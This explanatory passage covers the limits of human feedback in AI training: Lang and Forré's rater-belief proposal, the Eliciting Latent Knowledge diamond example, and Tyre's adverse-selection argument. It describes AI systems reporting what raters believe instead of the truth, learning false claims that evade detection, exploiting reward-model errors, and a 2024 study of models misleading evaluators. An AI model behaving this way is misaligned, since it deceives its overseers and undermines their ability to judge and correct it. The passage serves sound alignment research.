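Comparisons create a further difficulty because they determine scores only up to an unknown constant. This is harmless if the total strength of all the features is always the same, but in a foundation model it usually varies, so the constant can change the reward for some courses of events more than for others.

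Lang and Forré did not test the proposal. They suggest starting with simulated people in small worlds, where researchers would know the beliefs exactly and could calculate the remaining ambiguity in advance. Researchers could also use sparse autoencoders to check whether a network meant to represent a person's beliefs lacks the features that the person misses.

### Telling the truth or predicting the rater

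Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a closely related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The people would see nothing wrong, but the system's internal state might contain the information that the diamond is gone.

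The developers would like to train a *reporter*, a program that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it on cases where they know the answer. But in those cases, a reporter that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe gives the same answers as one that reports the truth. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, which is when the developers most need the truth.

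Mistakes in the training answers make this worse. Suppose people answer 1,000 training questions and get 50 wrong because the camera misled them. A reporter that gives true answers matches 950 of theirs, while one that predicts their beliefs can match all 1,000, so ordinary training will favour the second. If the developers found and removed the 50 mistakes, the two reporters would tie, and something other than the answers would determine which one training produces. If they could correct the 50 answers instead, these would become anchor items that favour the truthful reporter.

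Lang and Forré's proposal requires representing both the truth and the rater's belief, and keeping the two separate. If the activations meant to represent the rater's belief also encode the fact that the robot's hand is empty, the learner may attribute the rater's approval to the empty hand. If the activations meant to represent the truth encode only what a rater would believe, the learner will reward the appearance of a grasped ball.

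### Missed features and changing errors

The person at the faulty screen always reports a colour, and each report carries information about the block. But raters can miss a feature altogether, such as a security flaw, and modelling their errors with a flip rate or a lower b won't then reveal that they would object to it if they noticed it.

Another approach is to help raters notice more before they judge. Lang and Forré describe research in which criticisms written by a language model helped people find flaws they would have missed in summaries. In *debate*, a related method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. This help reduces the error at its source, but raters then need a reason to trust the AI that advises them.

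The faulty screen also swaps the colours the same way whatever the learner does, but raters' errors can change as training changes the answers they see. Tyre describes this as adverse selection, because training discourages the misrepresentations that raters catch and encourages those they miss.

Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers contain a false claim, and raters notice 8 of them. If training eliminates the kinds of false claim that raters notice, the 90 correct answers and the 2 with unnoticed false claims remain. The raters' detection rate has fallen from 80 per cent to zero, although they are as careful as before. A developer who relied on the old figure would see that raters had found no false claims and conclude that there were probably none left. If the 2 false answers also get better ratings than the correct ones, further training will make such answers more common.

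Lang and Forré cite a similar case with real people, a 2024 study in which language models misled evaluators with limited time or expertise into overestimating how well the models had answered questions or written programs.

Tyre considered asking people to rate a fixed collection of outcomes instead, so the AI system could not influence which outcomes they saw. But a reward model trained on those ratings would supply the feedback, and the system could learn to exploit the reward model's errors in the same way. A correction based on the original outcomes could also fail on new ones the system finds. To keep a correction accurate, developers would have to measure the errors again as the system's outputs change, using new outputs whose quality they can establish without the same raters.
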